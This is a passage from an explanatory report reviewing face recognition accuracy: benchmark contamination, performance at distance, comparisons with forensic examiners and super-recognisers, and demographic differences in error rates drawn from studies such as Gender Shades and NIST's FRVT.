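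The training column suggests that data mattered a great deal, but these systems also differed in design. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017), in *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition*, therefore released a public training set of 4.7 million photographs of 672,000 people and required all participants to train only on it. Some systems did about as well as those trained on huge private collections, and some did better than they had with their own data. Good public data could make up for much of the companies' advantage. But scale was still a problem, since the highest scores on MegaFace and another million-scale benchmark were about 75 percent.

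Later systems closed most of this gap for good photographs. The best algorithms in the US government's mugshot searches ranked the right person first about 99.9 percent of the time. Mugshots are much easier to match than Flickr pictures, so the improvement from 70 to 99.9 percent is partly due to the change of photographs.

### Lookalikes and poor photographs

Police often have to compare a poor image with a standard photograph of a suspect. Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023), in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, modelled this task on an eyewitness line-up. They gave the software a probe image and six photographs, one of the same person and five of decoys. The software had to give the right photograph the highest similarity score, which would happen one time in six by guessing.

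They tested FaceNet and ArcFace, a later and widely used network, on photographs of real people from the web. FaceNet chose correctly 73.1 percent of the time and ArcFace 82.7 percent, against published accuracies of 95 to 99 percent. They also produced 200,000 computer-generated pictures of 8,000 invented people, so that they could change one condition at a time:

| Probe, computer-generated faces | FaceNet | ArcFace |
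|---|---|---|
| No added difficulty | 75.5% | 95.6% |
| Dark glasses or a mask | 68.2% | 91.4% |
| Head turned more than 30 degrees | 70.5% | 93.8% |
| Low light | 75.1% | 95.9% |
| All three | 63.1% | 88.4% |

The study's abstract reports a fall from more than 95 percent to "as low as 65%", which corresponds to the FaceNet result in the last row. Poor images account for only part of that fall. For each probe, the researchers had picked as decoys the five faces that the network itself rated most similar. With less similar decoys, FaceNet's accuracy on clear images rose from 75.5 to 94.9 percent. Close lookalikes therefore lowered FaceNet's accuracy by about 19 points, and the glasses, masks, turned heads and low light together by another 12.

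Using the hardest decoys is reasonable for police work, because a search of a large database returns the strangers whom the software rates as most similar. But choosing among six lookalikes is a different task from judging random pairs, so the drop from 95 percent does not measure how much a poor image harms a given comparison. There is also reason not to apply one system's failure to another, since ArcFace was still more accurate under all three difficulties than FaceNet was under none.

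Even sharp photographs can be hard to match if the tester chooses the pairs carefully. In *What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) built two tests from a collection of frontal photographs with plain backgrounds and indoor lighting. In the first, same-person pairs showed a man clean-shaven in one picture and fully bearded in the other, while different-person pairs showed two bearded men. In the second, same-person pairs combined an overexposed face with an underexposed one, while different-person pairs showed two faces of similar brightness.

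Fifteen networks that scored at least 99.7 percent on LFW scored between 90 and 96 percent on the beard test and between 81 and 84 percent on the exposure test. They scored about 99.8 percent on random pairs from the same collection, so the quality of the collection did not cause the lower scores. The exposure test exaggerates the difficulty of ordinary use, since the researchers kept the pairs that were hardest for a face matcher. The two tests still show that beards or bad lighting can cause many errors in systems with almost perfect LFW scores.

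### Better scores at strict limits, and people shared with the training data

Public systems now do far better than Megvii's did at an FMR of 1 in 100,000. Dai and colleagues list three networks that accept between 94 and 96 percent of true matches on IJB-C at that limit. On another test set, a network trained on an older collection missed 9.9 percent of true matches, while one trained on WebFace42M, a set of 42 million photographs, missed 3.0 percent. None of these tests uses Megvii's identity photographs, so they do not measure exactly how much newer systems would reduce the original 34 percent miss rate.

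Some of the improvement may not be real. A network usually recognises people from its training set more easily than strangers, and LFW's rules forbid training on anyone in the test. But developers collected both training and test photographs from the web, where the same celebrities appear often. *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) checked LFW against MS1MV2, a training set of 5.8 million photographs. For each test image, a separate network found the two most similar training images, and people judged all 24,000 pairs. About 47 percent of the people in the LFW test were also in MS1MV2, and 5 percent of the test images had a duplicate or near-duplicate there.

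To measure the effect, they trained six types of network on versions of MS1MV2 with and without the shared people, keeping the sets the same size. Including the shared people, with their labels corrected, raised average accuracy on LFW and two harder variants by 0.01 to 0.13 points. Without the corrections, including them slightly lowered the scores of four of the six networks. The inflation in plain accuracy was small but large enough to matter in a ranking, because the best and worst of the six methods differed by only 0.17 points on average across five tests.

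Dai and colleagues found a much larger effect at strict error limits. They tested a network trained on WebFace42M on another large collection, MS1MV3. In an audit, they found that 88.6 percent of the people in MS1MV3 were also in the training data. They then removed those people and some duplicate identities from the test and set the thresholds again, without changing the network.

| FMR | Missed true matches, everyone included | Missed true matches, shared people removed | Increase |
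|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

The increase has two causes. True matches of people outside the training data score lower, so the network misses more of them at any given threshold. The threshold also has to rise. Training pushes apart the faces of different people in the training set, which removes the high similarity scores that some pairs of them would otherwise get. These rare scores hardly affect plain accuracy, but they determine the threshold at an FMR of one in a million. Dai and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.339 with everyone included and 0.527 after removing the people who were also in the training data. An operator who used 0.339 would accept strangers far more often than one time in a million.

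Removing the same number of people at random did not produce the effect, so the smaller size of the test was not the cause. The audit's method could still explain some of it, because the audit identified shared people by how closely their photographs matched. People with poor photographs were more likely to go undetected and stay in the test, where they would raise the miss rate. The overlap was also unusually large. On IJB-C, the audit flagged 14.3 percent of the people as present in WebFace42M, and a check by eye suggested that about 10 percent really were. Published IJB-C scores are therefore probably less inflated than the table suggests, although nobody has measured by how much.

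Dai and colleagues also built a test of 150,000 people after removing everyone their audit matched to the network's training data. With four random web photographs of each person, the network missed 11.7 percent of true matches at an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and 18.5 percent at 1 in a million. With the first four photographs on file for each person, which tend to be more alike, it missed 0.4 and 0.9 percent. At the stricter limit, the choice of photographs changed the miss rate about twentyfold, more than removing the shared people had done in the earlier experiment.

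When photographs are similar and well taken, strict limits are no longer the obstacle they were in 2015. In a US government test, one network missed only 0.34 percent of true matches between visa photographs at an FMR of one in a million. But a strict limit can still cause a network to miss more than a tenth of true matches when the pictures are varied and show people who were not in its training data.

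### Faces at 100 metres

Distance remains a serious problem, mainly because a distant face covers few pixels. In *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) recorded 70 volunteers outdoors to imitate a border crossing. The volunteers first filmed their own faces with a phone, as a traveller might when registering from home. Cameras then filmed them from up to 100 metres away, at ground level and from the third floor of a building. The researchers compared the recordings using four recent networks, with thresholds that gave FMRs of 1 percent and 0.1 percent on IJB-C.

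| Camera, at 100 metres | Result |
|---|---|
| Zoom lens, third floor | 0.4 to 2.5% of true matches missed |
| No zoom, ground level | At best, about 80% of true matches accepted |
| No zoom, third floor | Equal error rates of 37 to 44% |

An equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the networks did little better than chance in the last row. The zoom lens was also on the third floor, so the camera's height cannot be the whole explanation. An average face measured 210 by 250 pixels with zoom. Without zoom, it measured 18 by 22, with about four pixels between the pupils.

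The ground-level result of 80 percent was the best that any network achieved, and it required 40 video frames of the distant person and ten pictures from the phone. It also used the looser of the two thresholds, which would produce about 10,000 false matches in a search of a million people. All four networks became almost perfect as the volunteers walked close to the camera, but people had to come closer when the threshold was stricter. The 70 volunteers were too few to test an FMR of one in a million, and thresholds chosen on IJB-C may give a different FMR on such small faces.

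The ranking of the four networks changed with the images. LVFace, the largest, made the fewest errors with the zoom lens but had the highest error rate from the third floor without it. EdgeFace, the smallest, made the most errors with zoom but outperformed LVFace without it. Komaty and colleagues suggest that large networks may rely on fine detail that a distant image lacks. An agency that chose a network by its results on clear images would have bought the worst of the four for an unzoomed camera on the third floor.

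The researchers did not ask people to judge the same recordings, so the study does not show whether a guard would have done better. A US research programme called BRIAR aims to recognise people from more than 300 metres away, through turbulent air or from towers and drones. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, a 2025 survey of this work, describes identifying people in aerial footage as very challenging even for humans.

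## Comparisons with trained examiners, 2018 onwards

The human scores used as benchmarks for software in 2014 and 2015 came from online workers. Courts rely on forensic examiners, who compare faces for a living and may spend days or weeks on one identification. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) was the first study to test examiners and modern neural networks on the same task. The newest network scored slightly higher than the median examiner. This result is the strongest evidence that face recognition software has reached the level of skilled people.

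### Five groups of people and four networks

The study tested 184 people. Of these, 57 were facial examiners from five continents, who carry out the slow, rigorous comparisons that can support testimony in court. Another 30 were facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons to generate leads for the police. Thirteen were super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces but no forensic training. The comparison groups were 53 fingerprint examiners, who have forensic training but none with faces, and 31 students, who represented the general public.

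Everyone judged the same 20 pairs of photographs, of which 12 showed the same person and 8 showed different people. They rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Students did the test in one sitting. Everyone else had three months, and the examiners and reviewers could use the tools and methods of their own laboratories. The test was short because examiners had said they were willing to compare 20 pairs in three months.

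The four networks dated from 2015 to 2017. None had been trained on images from the collection used for the test, so the faces were new to both the networks and the people.

Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises the trade-off between false matches and misses across all thresholds. If s is the rating of a randomly chosen same-person pair and d the rating of a randomly chosen different-person pair, then

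AUC = P(s > d) + ½ P(s = d)

Guessing gives 0.5, and 1.0 means that every same-person pair received a higher rating than every different-person pair. The table shows the median for each group and the score of each network.

| Who or what took the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Network A2017b | 0.96 |
| **Forensic examiners** | 0.93 |
| **Facial reviewers** | 0.87 |
| Network A2017a | 0.85 |
| **Super-recognisers** | 0.83 |
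| **Fingerprint examiners** | 0.76 |
| Network A2016 | 0.76 |
| **Students** | 0.68 |
| Network A2015 | 0.68 |

The algorithm A2015, which anyone could download, matched the median student. Two years later, A2017b outscored 73 percent of the combined group of examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers, though 35 percent of the examiners did better than it.

The other main result was that combining an examiner's judgments with a network's could improve accuracy. The researchers rescaled each network's similarity scores to the range of the human ratings and averaged the two. One examiner combined with A2017b reached a median AUC of 1.0 and was more accurate than two examiners combined. Even A2016, which was far less accurate than the typical examiner, helped an examiner as much as a second examiner did, but A2015 did not help.

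### What twenty pairs can show

With 12 same-person and eight different-person pairs, each AUC rests on 12 × 8 = 96 comparisons between ratings. A2017b put four of the 96 in the wrong order, and the median examiner about seven. Rating just one same-person pair below all eight different-person pairs would lower a participant's AUC by 8/96, or 0.08, more than twice the gap between A2017b and the median examiner. The result supports the claim that the network performed in the range of professionals, but it can't establish whether the network or the professionals were better.

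The choice of pairs probably favoured the networks. The researchers started with 9,307 photographs of 507 people and looked for pairs that leading algorithms from 2006 had got wrong. They then used earlier experiments to find pairs that students and examiners had also got wrong. None of the four networks took part in this screening, so it put people at a disadvantage. Megvii's use of its own system's failures had the opposite effect. Nobody has measured how much the screening lowered the human scores.

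The photographs were also better than many that the police receive. They were all taken with a six-megapixel camera within one academic year, and the faces were roughly frontal, although the lighting and expressions varied. Phillips and colleagues left low-quality images, video, changes of viewpoint and demographically diverse faces to future work.

A more serious limit is that an AUC needs no threshold, so the study did not test the network at an operating point. The examiners' error rates can be worked out from their answers, which Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, list pair by pair:

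| Rating counted as a match | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or higher | 13.6% | 21.5% |
| +2 or higher | 6.1% | 48.1% |
| +3 only | 0.9% | 76.9% |

Examiners almost never gave their highest rating to pairs showing different people, but they gave it to only a quarter of the true matches. These rates apply only to pairs chosen for their difficulty and would be much lower for random strangers. The 2018 paper gives no such rates for A2017b, and eight different-person pairs were too few to produce useful ones. Even a perfect result on eight pairs is compatible with a false match rate of 31 percent on pairs of that kind, by the same calculation that showed Labeled Faces in the Wild to be too small. Large searches require false match rates thousands of times lower.

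Aggadi and colleagues also question how much certainty an examiner's opinion carries. For each pair of photographs, they calculated a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the examiners' answers were if the photographs showed one person than if they showed two. The highest ratio was about 27, for a pair on which 30 of the 57 examiners had said that the evidence "strongly" supported a match. One professional association uses "strong support" for ratios of 1,000 to 10,000. The calculation pools all the examiners and depends on the difficulty of the test, so an opinion on an easier case could justify more certainty. Still, software that performs as well as examiners on such pairs has not reached the certainty that the examiners' wording implies.

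### A second test with similar results

The ranking was much the same on a separate set of photographs. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) used the 2018 proficiency test of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, which has 20 pairs of photographs meant to resemble high-quality casework. The mean AUC was 91.0% for 16 examiners, 88.0% for 37 super-recognisers, 87.6% for ten publicly available networks and 76.2% for 106 novices. The differences among the examiners, super-recognisers and networks were not statistically significant, though with so few pairs and participants the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

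Nineteen forensic laboratories also submitted answers, each agreed by a team of two to seven people. The teams averaged 97.4 percent, significantly better than any group of individuals and better than the networks. A laboratory that already works in teams would therefore lose accuracy by switching to a network that only equals a lone examiner. The teams' advantage may come simply from pooling several opinions, since averaging the answers of two or three individual experts produced similar scores.

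Groups with similar accuracy made different mistakes. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident claims that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no errors of this kind, and answered "inconclusive" about 9 percent of the time, against 0.3 percent for the super-recognisers. The examiners took 8.7 hours on average over the 20 pairs, and the super-recognisers took 1.1. Towler and colleagues consider super-recognisers better suited to watching crowds or checking search results, where further investigation can correct a false match, and examiners better suited to giving evidence in court.

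### From pairs to candidate lists

Human accuracy depends on the task as well as the person. Towler and colleagues gave seven super-recognisers two further tests and compared their scores with published scores for examiners and students. In one test, they judged 40 pairs of photographs that showed the body as well as the face. In the other, they had 18 seconds to match a passport applicant's photograph to one of eight others or say that the person was absent.

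| Group | Pairs | Candidate list | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 97% | 76% | 21 points |
| Examiners | 90% | 69% | 21 points |
| Students | 82% | 46% | 36 points |

Several features made the list harder. The incorrect candidates were lookalikes that face recognition software had selected from the whole Australian passport database. When the right person was present, the older photograph was on average about ten years old for adults and five for children and adolescents. There were also nine possible answers instead of two. The right person was absent from half the lists, so somebody who always answered "absent" would have scored 50 percent, more than the students did, without detecting any fraud.

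Different examiners and students took each test, and only seven examiners did the candidate lists, so part of the fall in their scores may reflect who took part. The super-recognisers' fall is easier to interpret because the same small group took both tests. *Selecting police super-recognisers*, by Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), found similar accuracy on the candidate lists with new participants. Eleven police officers who had passed strict selection tests averaged 73 percent, and nobody got every list right.

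Towler and colleagues did not test a network on the candidate lists, so these scores do not compare people with machines. They do show that when a system performs as well as examiners on pairs of faces, it has equalled them on only one of their tasks.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) designed the list test in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* to resemble the work of passport officers. The 24 officers they tested used such software daily and had spent an average of eight years in the job, but they were no more accurate than untrained people. In a government test, the software placed the right person among the top eight candidates about 90 percent of the time. If a reviewer then recognises that person only half the time, the software and reviewer together find the right person about 45 percent of the time. The list test was unrealistic in one respect, because real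 lists very rarely contain a match, and reviewers who seldom see one may make a different mix of errors.

### Individuals, strangers and familiar faces

Accuracy also varies widely among people with the same job, which averages do not show. In the 2018 study, at least one examiner, one reviewer and one super-recogniser scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone with a perfect score. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier experiment in which passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs on identity cards. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to experience or training.

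Short courses help only a little. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a study of repeated judgments by the same person, cites improvements of around 6 percent from courses lasting hours or days, and in some cases no improvement. Selection can help more, but few people qualify. Of the 1,600 police employees Dunn and colleagues screened, only 15 met the strict standard on all three tests.

All these tests used unfamiliar faces, so none measured the advantage people have with faces they know. A relative can draw on years of seeing a man to recognise him in a security video, whereas an examiner who has never met him has only the photographs. In *Identity in the spotlight*, Searston and Carragher (2026) showed people four small circles of a face, three from one photograph and one from another, and asked whether the odd circle belonged to the same person. People answered more accurately when they knew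 the face. The advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the positions of the circles, which suggests that familiarity helps people fit features into a whole face rather than simply making each feature easier to recognise.

A claim of human-level performance with strangers' faces is little evidence of how software compares with a suspect's friends or colleagues. Even for work with strangers, the average untrained person is a weak standard, because an employer can select skilled people, train them and have them check one another. A2015 had already reached human level when measured against the students, but it scored 0.25 below the examiners on a scale where only 0.5 separates guessing from perfection.

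Students may also be a poor measure of what untrained people can do. *Solving the Border Control Problem*, a study of people with exceptional face recognition skills, notes that forensic experts in earlier research beat students on all three face-matching tests but beat untrained colleagues from their own organisation on only one. Students who take part for course credit may not try as hard as those colleagues.

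The word "expert" can mislead too. In *Masked Face Recognition* (2021), Damer, Boutros and colleagues compared four systems with 12 "human experts" on masked and unmasked faces, in a task meant to imitate border checks. The 12 had experience of developing biometric systems, which is different from experience of comparing faces.

### When a person improves on the machine

Combining people with machines works because they tend to make different mistakes. In the European test, ratings from people and networks broadly agreed on which same-person pairs were most alike. On different-person pairs, their ratings had a slight negative correlation (−0.19), so the strangers rated most alike by a network tended to be rated less alike by people. Averaging the two sets of ratings can cancel some of the errors.

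A simple model shows when averaging helps. Suppose a person and a network rate pairs on the same scale, the random error in the person's ratings is r times as large as the network's, and the two sets of errors have correlation ρ. Averaging the ratings gives

error variance of the average = (1 + r² + 2ρr) / 4 × error variance of the network

Averaging a person's judgments with the network's gives a worse result than the network alone if the person is much less accurate, because the person then adds more error than averaging removes. The average is better only if r² + 2ρr is less than 3, where r is the size of the person's errors relative to the network's and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, the person's can be up to 1.7 times as large as the network's. If the correlation is 0.5, the limit falls to 1.3.

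*Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) used data from 73 people who had judged 84 pairs of faces. The face recognition network alone had an AUC of 0.947. Pairing it with each person in turn raised the average to 0.962, but about a quarter of the pairings did worse than the network alone, the worst scoring 0.874. The researchers then paired the network only with people whose AUC was within 0.092 of its own, and used the network alone in place of the other pairings. The average rose to 0.969, and no result fell below the network's own AUC.

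The researchers repeated the analysis on the 2018 data. Pairing A2017b with each of the 184 people gave a mean AUC of 0.944, lower than the 0.958 it achieved alone, because the weakest participants pulled the mean down. The advantage of adding an examiner therefore does not extend to adding any person. The selective method may also work less well in practice than in the study, because the researchers chose the cut-off and measured its benefit on the same answers. An agency would need to know in advance how accurate each employee was on the relevant kind of image.

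Averaging independent ratings also differs from usual practice, in which a person checks matches the software has already made and may be swayed by its result. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) studied the checking task without telling people what the software had decided. They showed 801 untrained volunteers good-quality photographs of lookalikes whom four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. Volunteers accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches produced when the algorithms were set to a false match rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. They accepted 21 percent of those that remained at stricter settings, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

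The false matches that pass a stricter threshold are the hardest for people to catch. A strict threshold is still safer overall. Lowering the allowed false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 removes 99 percent of the software's false matches, which far outweighs the effect of reviewers accepting two and a half times as large a share of the rest. But an agency that assumes its reviewers will catch the same share at every threshold will overestimate their value. The choice of algorithm also matters, since reviewers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some algorithms as from others with similar accuracy.

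Reviewers also rejected some correct matches. The volunteers recognised only 67 percent of the true ones. The loss is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers had chosen true matches with unusually low scores, and three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different".

Researchers have only recently begun to test skilled people on real police images. In *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) analysed the results of 270 Berlin police officers on three laboratory tests and five tests made from authentic police material. The 68 who qualified as super-recognisers in the laboratory did better as a group on all five police tests, but the laboratory results did not reliably predict which individuals would do well. The study did not include software, and Ramon and Vowels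 write that the question of how super-recognisers compare with face recognition technology "remains unanswered".

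## Error rates by race, sex and age, 2018 to 2026

A single accuracy figure averages over everyone in the photographs, so it can hide high error rates for particular groups. If a group makes up 5 percent of the pairs in a test and the system gets 5 percent of those pairs wrong, the errors lower the overall score by only 0.25 percentage points. This could easily happen with Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which by one estimate was 77.5 percent male and 83.5 percent white. A demographic differential is a difference in error rates, at the same threshold, between groups defined by race, sex or age.

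### Guessing a person's sex

Much of the public debate about demographic differences in error rates began with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested software that guesses from one photograph whether a person is male or female. This task differs from face recognition because the software does not compare two faces or identify anyone.

Lighter-skinned people made up 80 percent of one existing test set and 86 percent of another. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. Of the members, 45 percent were women and 46 percent had darker skin by this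 measure.

In April and May 2017, "Gender Shades" tested the portraits on Megvii's Face++ and on products from Microsoft and IBM. The table gives the share of people whose sex each product got wrong.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
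| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the test set but accounted for at least 61 percent of each product's errors.

The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included both lighter and darker faces. The products still misclassified between 24 and 36 percent of darker-skinned women, and at most 1.6 percent of lighter-skinned men or women. The test could not separate skin colour from other features that may go with it, such as face shape or how people present their gender.

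*Actionable Auditing*, a 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini, found that all three companies in the first audit had released new versions within seven months and reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31 and 23 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively. The quick improvement suggests that the original gap was not a fixed limit of the technology. But the three companies knew about the benchmark by then, so their gains on other photographs may have been smaller.

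### NIST's study of 189 algorithms

*Gender Shades* was widely cited as evidence about face recognition, although it had not tested any face recognition systems. NIST, the US standards agency, investigated whether those systems had similar problems. Its report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people.

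The photographs came from four government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The first three contain mostly good portraits, while the border photographs are poorer because officers take them quickly. Only the mugshots were labeled by race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

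"Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects" (NIST, 2019) found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rates of false non-matches, or missed matches, usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

The largest experiment compared 442,019 application photographs with 441,517 photographs of other people, making about 195 billion comparisons per algorithm. Each algorithm used a single threshold, set to give a false match rate (FMR) of 3 in 100,000 on mugshots. FMRs were usually highest for people born in East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. They were two to five times as high for women as for men, and higher for the oldest adults and youngest children than for middle-aged people. Among the US mugshots, FMRs were highest for American Indians and were also elevated for Black and Asian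 people.

As in LFW, pairing people at random makes the task easier. Comparing only people of the same sex, age group and country raised the FMR more than tenfold.

Algorithms from East Asia often showed a different pattern. The table compares an algorithm from Imperial College London, among the more accurate in the study, with one from the Chinese company Yitu. It lists false matches per 100,000 comparisons between men aged 35 to 50 from the same country, converted from the logarithms on NIST's charts.

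| Country of birth | Imperial College | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Ghana | 62 | 19 |
| China | 102 | 3.0 |
| Vietnam | 148 | 11 |
| Somalia | 676 | 251 |

Yitu's algorithm had almost the same false match rate for Chinese and Polish men, while Imperial's produced 30 times as many false matches for Chinese men as for Polish men. Algorithms from Megvii, Dahua and Hikvision also did well on Chinese faces, but those from two other Chinese developers, SenseTime and Deepglint, showed the usual excess of false matches. The few algorithms from India and Bangladesh did not have lower false match rates for South Asian faces. Yitu's results were more uniform, as Grother and colleagues say, but its false match rate for Somali men was still nearly 80 times its rate for Polish men.

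Misses followed a different pattern from false matches. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest FNMRs, and Asian and American Indian people the highest. In the border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates. The researchers link this reversal to image quality, since the police take mugshots with equipment meant to produce good pictures of people of every race. Differences in the time between photographs may also have affected the mugshot results. Judged only by misses in mugshots, the software would seem to work best for Black people, even though it falsely matched them more often than white people.

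Some of the best search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positive rates between demographic groups. They included one from the French company Idemia and one from the Japanese company NEC, which was by many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested. Their false positive rates also stayed about the same as the gallery grew. A search algorithm can use the other faces in the gallery to adjust its scores, which is impossible for software that compares only two photographs.

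### How one threshold produces different error rates

A modest difference in scores can produce a hundredfold difference in errors. Suppose scores for pairs of different people in group A follow a bell curve, and the operator sets the threshold 4.26 standard deviations above the average. About 1 pair in 100,000 scores that high. Suppose group B's scores have the same spread but an average 1.17 standard deviations higher. The threshold is then only 3.09 standard deviations above B's average, and 1 pair in 1,000 passes it.

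The ratio between the groups' FMRs depends on the threshold, so a ratio quoted without its threshold means little. If the operator lowers the threshold to two standard deviations above A's average, the FMRs become about 2 percent and 20 percent, a ratio of only nine. The accuracy figures used in academic tests barely reflect these differences in FMR. Raising the FMR from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 lowers accuracy on a balanced test by 0.05 percentage points, or about three of LFW's 6,000 pairs.

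A system usually cannot adjust its threshold to the group of the person in the photograph, though separate thresholds are possible in principle. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that compare groups' miss rates at the same false match rate. This comparison implicitly gives each group its own threshold and hides the difference in false matches that would occur in use.

The effect is larger in a search because false matches add up across the gallery. With the original threshold and a gallery of 10,000 people, a search for someone who is not in it produces an average of 0.1 false matches if everyone belongs to group A, and 10 if everyone belongs to group B.

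Real galleries are mixed. For algorithms that search by making separate comparisons, NIST (2022) gives the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for a person from group i as

FPIRᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^nⱼ ≈ Σⱼ nⱼ × FMRᵢⱼ

where nⱼ is the number of people from group j in the gallery and FMRᵢⱼ is the false match rate between the two groups. The approximation holds when the result is well below 1, but the sum always equals the expected number of false matches. If the FMR between A and B is 1 in a million, a gallery of 10,000 gives these averages:

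| People in the gallery | False matches for a search from A | False matches for a search from B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 from A, 1,000 from B | 0.09 | 1.0 | 11 |
| 5,000 from each | 0.06 | 5.0 | 91 |
| 1,000 from A, 9,000 from B | 0.02 | 9.0 | 474 |

The software is the same in every row. A group that the police arrest more often will have more faces in a mugshot gallery, so its members will be falsely matched more often even if the false match rate is the same for every group.

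### Training data, exposure and similar faces

NIST's 2019 study measured these differences but did not try to explain them. The results for Chinese algorithms are the best evidence that training data matter. Yitu said in 2017 that its training set included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals, and a network trained on many faces from one population has more chance to learn to tell them apart. The evidence is indirect, because companies rarely disclose their training data and the algorithms also differ in design.

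Poor exposure mainly explains misses. Default camera settings often suit lighter skin, and an underexposed photograph of a dark face loses detail that the software needs. A camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person can also cause misses. But the large differences in false matches also appear in well-lit portraits, so better cameras alone would not remove them.

A third proposed cause is that faces within some groups resemble one another more closely. NIST's current page, *FRTE Demographics*, attributes false matches mainly to similar anatomy, and lists too few training examples from a group as a possible reason for that group's raised scores. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the similarity a network computes between two faces depends on which features it has learned to use. Yitu's algorithm distinguished Chinese faces as well as Polish ones, so Chinese faces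 could not have been inherently too alike to distinguish.

The high error rates for Somali faces are still unexplained. Grother and colleagues considered wrong labels and too small a sample as explanations, and rejected both. Most of the Somali women wore headdresses that covered their hair and ears, but the men rarely did, and they had high error rates too.

### The human comparison

People also tend to recognise faces of their own race better than those of other races, which psychologists call the other-race effect. A common explanation is that people get more practice with the faces around them, much as a network is trained on a particular set of faces. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that human reviewers' accuracy varies with race and sex, and particularly with whether the reviewer and the person photographed belong to the same group.

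A claim that software matches people for every group therefore needs a human baseline for every group. Suppose a system wrongly accepts 2 percent of lookalikes from group A and 2 percent from group B, while reviewers from group A wrongly accept 1 percent of those from A and 5 percent of those from B. The system is then worse than these reviewers on group A and better on group B. The comparison might be reversed with reviewers from group B.

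The human tests behind the main parity claims do not compare human error rates across demographic groups. The 2007 comparison with students used only white faces, and the LFW figure pooled everyone in the set. The 2018 comparison with forensic examiners left demographically diverse faces to later work. The available evidence can therefore show that an algorithm makes more errors on one group than another, but usually not whether a person doing the same job would show a smaller gap.

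Human review may also fail to correct the software's bias. A search tends to return lookalikes from the same group as the probe. If the reviewer belongs to another group, the other-race effect would make these candidates harder to tell apart.

### The industry's objections

The Security Industry Association (2020), a US trade group, objected to "misleading conclusions" drawn from the NIST study. It said the results showed that face recognition worked far better across racial groups than the press had reported. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, it added that a ratio between two error rates can look alarming even when both are tiny, and that NIST's logarithmic charts emphasise such ratios.

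This is a reasonable objection for one-to-one checks. If an FMR of 3 in 100,000 rises a hundredfold, the system still rejects 997 of 1,000 impostors. Grother and colleagues compare the loss of security to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one. The objection is much weaker for searches, because the number of false matches grows with the size of the gallery. In a gallery of 10,000 people from the affected group, the same increase raises the average number of false matches per search from 0.3 to 30.

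The industry also had grounds to object to sweeping statements about the technology, since some algorithms in the study had no detectable difference in false positive rates between demographic groups. NIST declined to average its results across algorithms because a buyer normally uses only one. A result for one developer's algorithm, whether NEC's or a university's, does not show how well another's performs.

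### NIST's current tables

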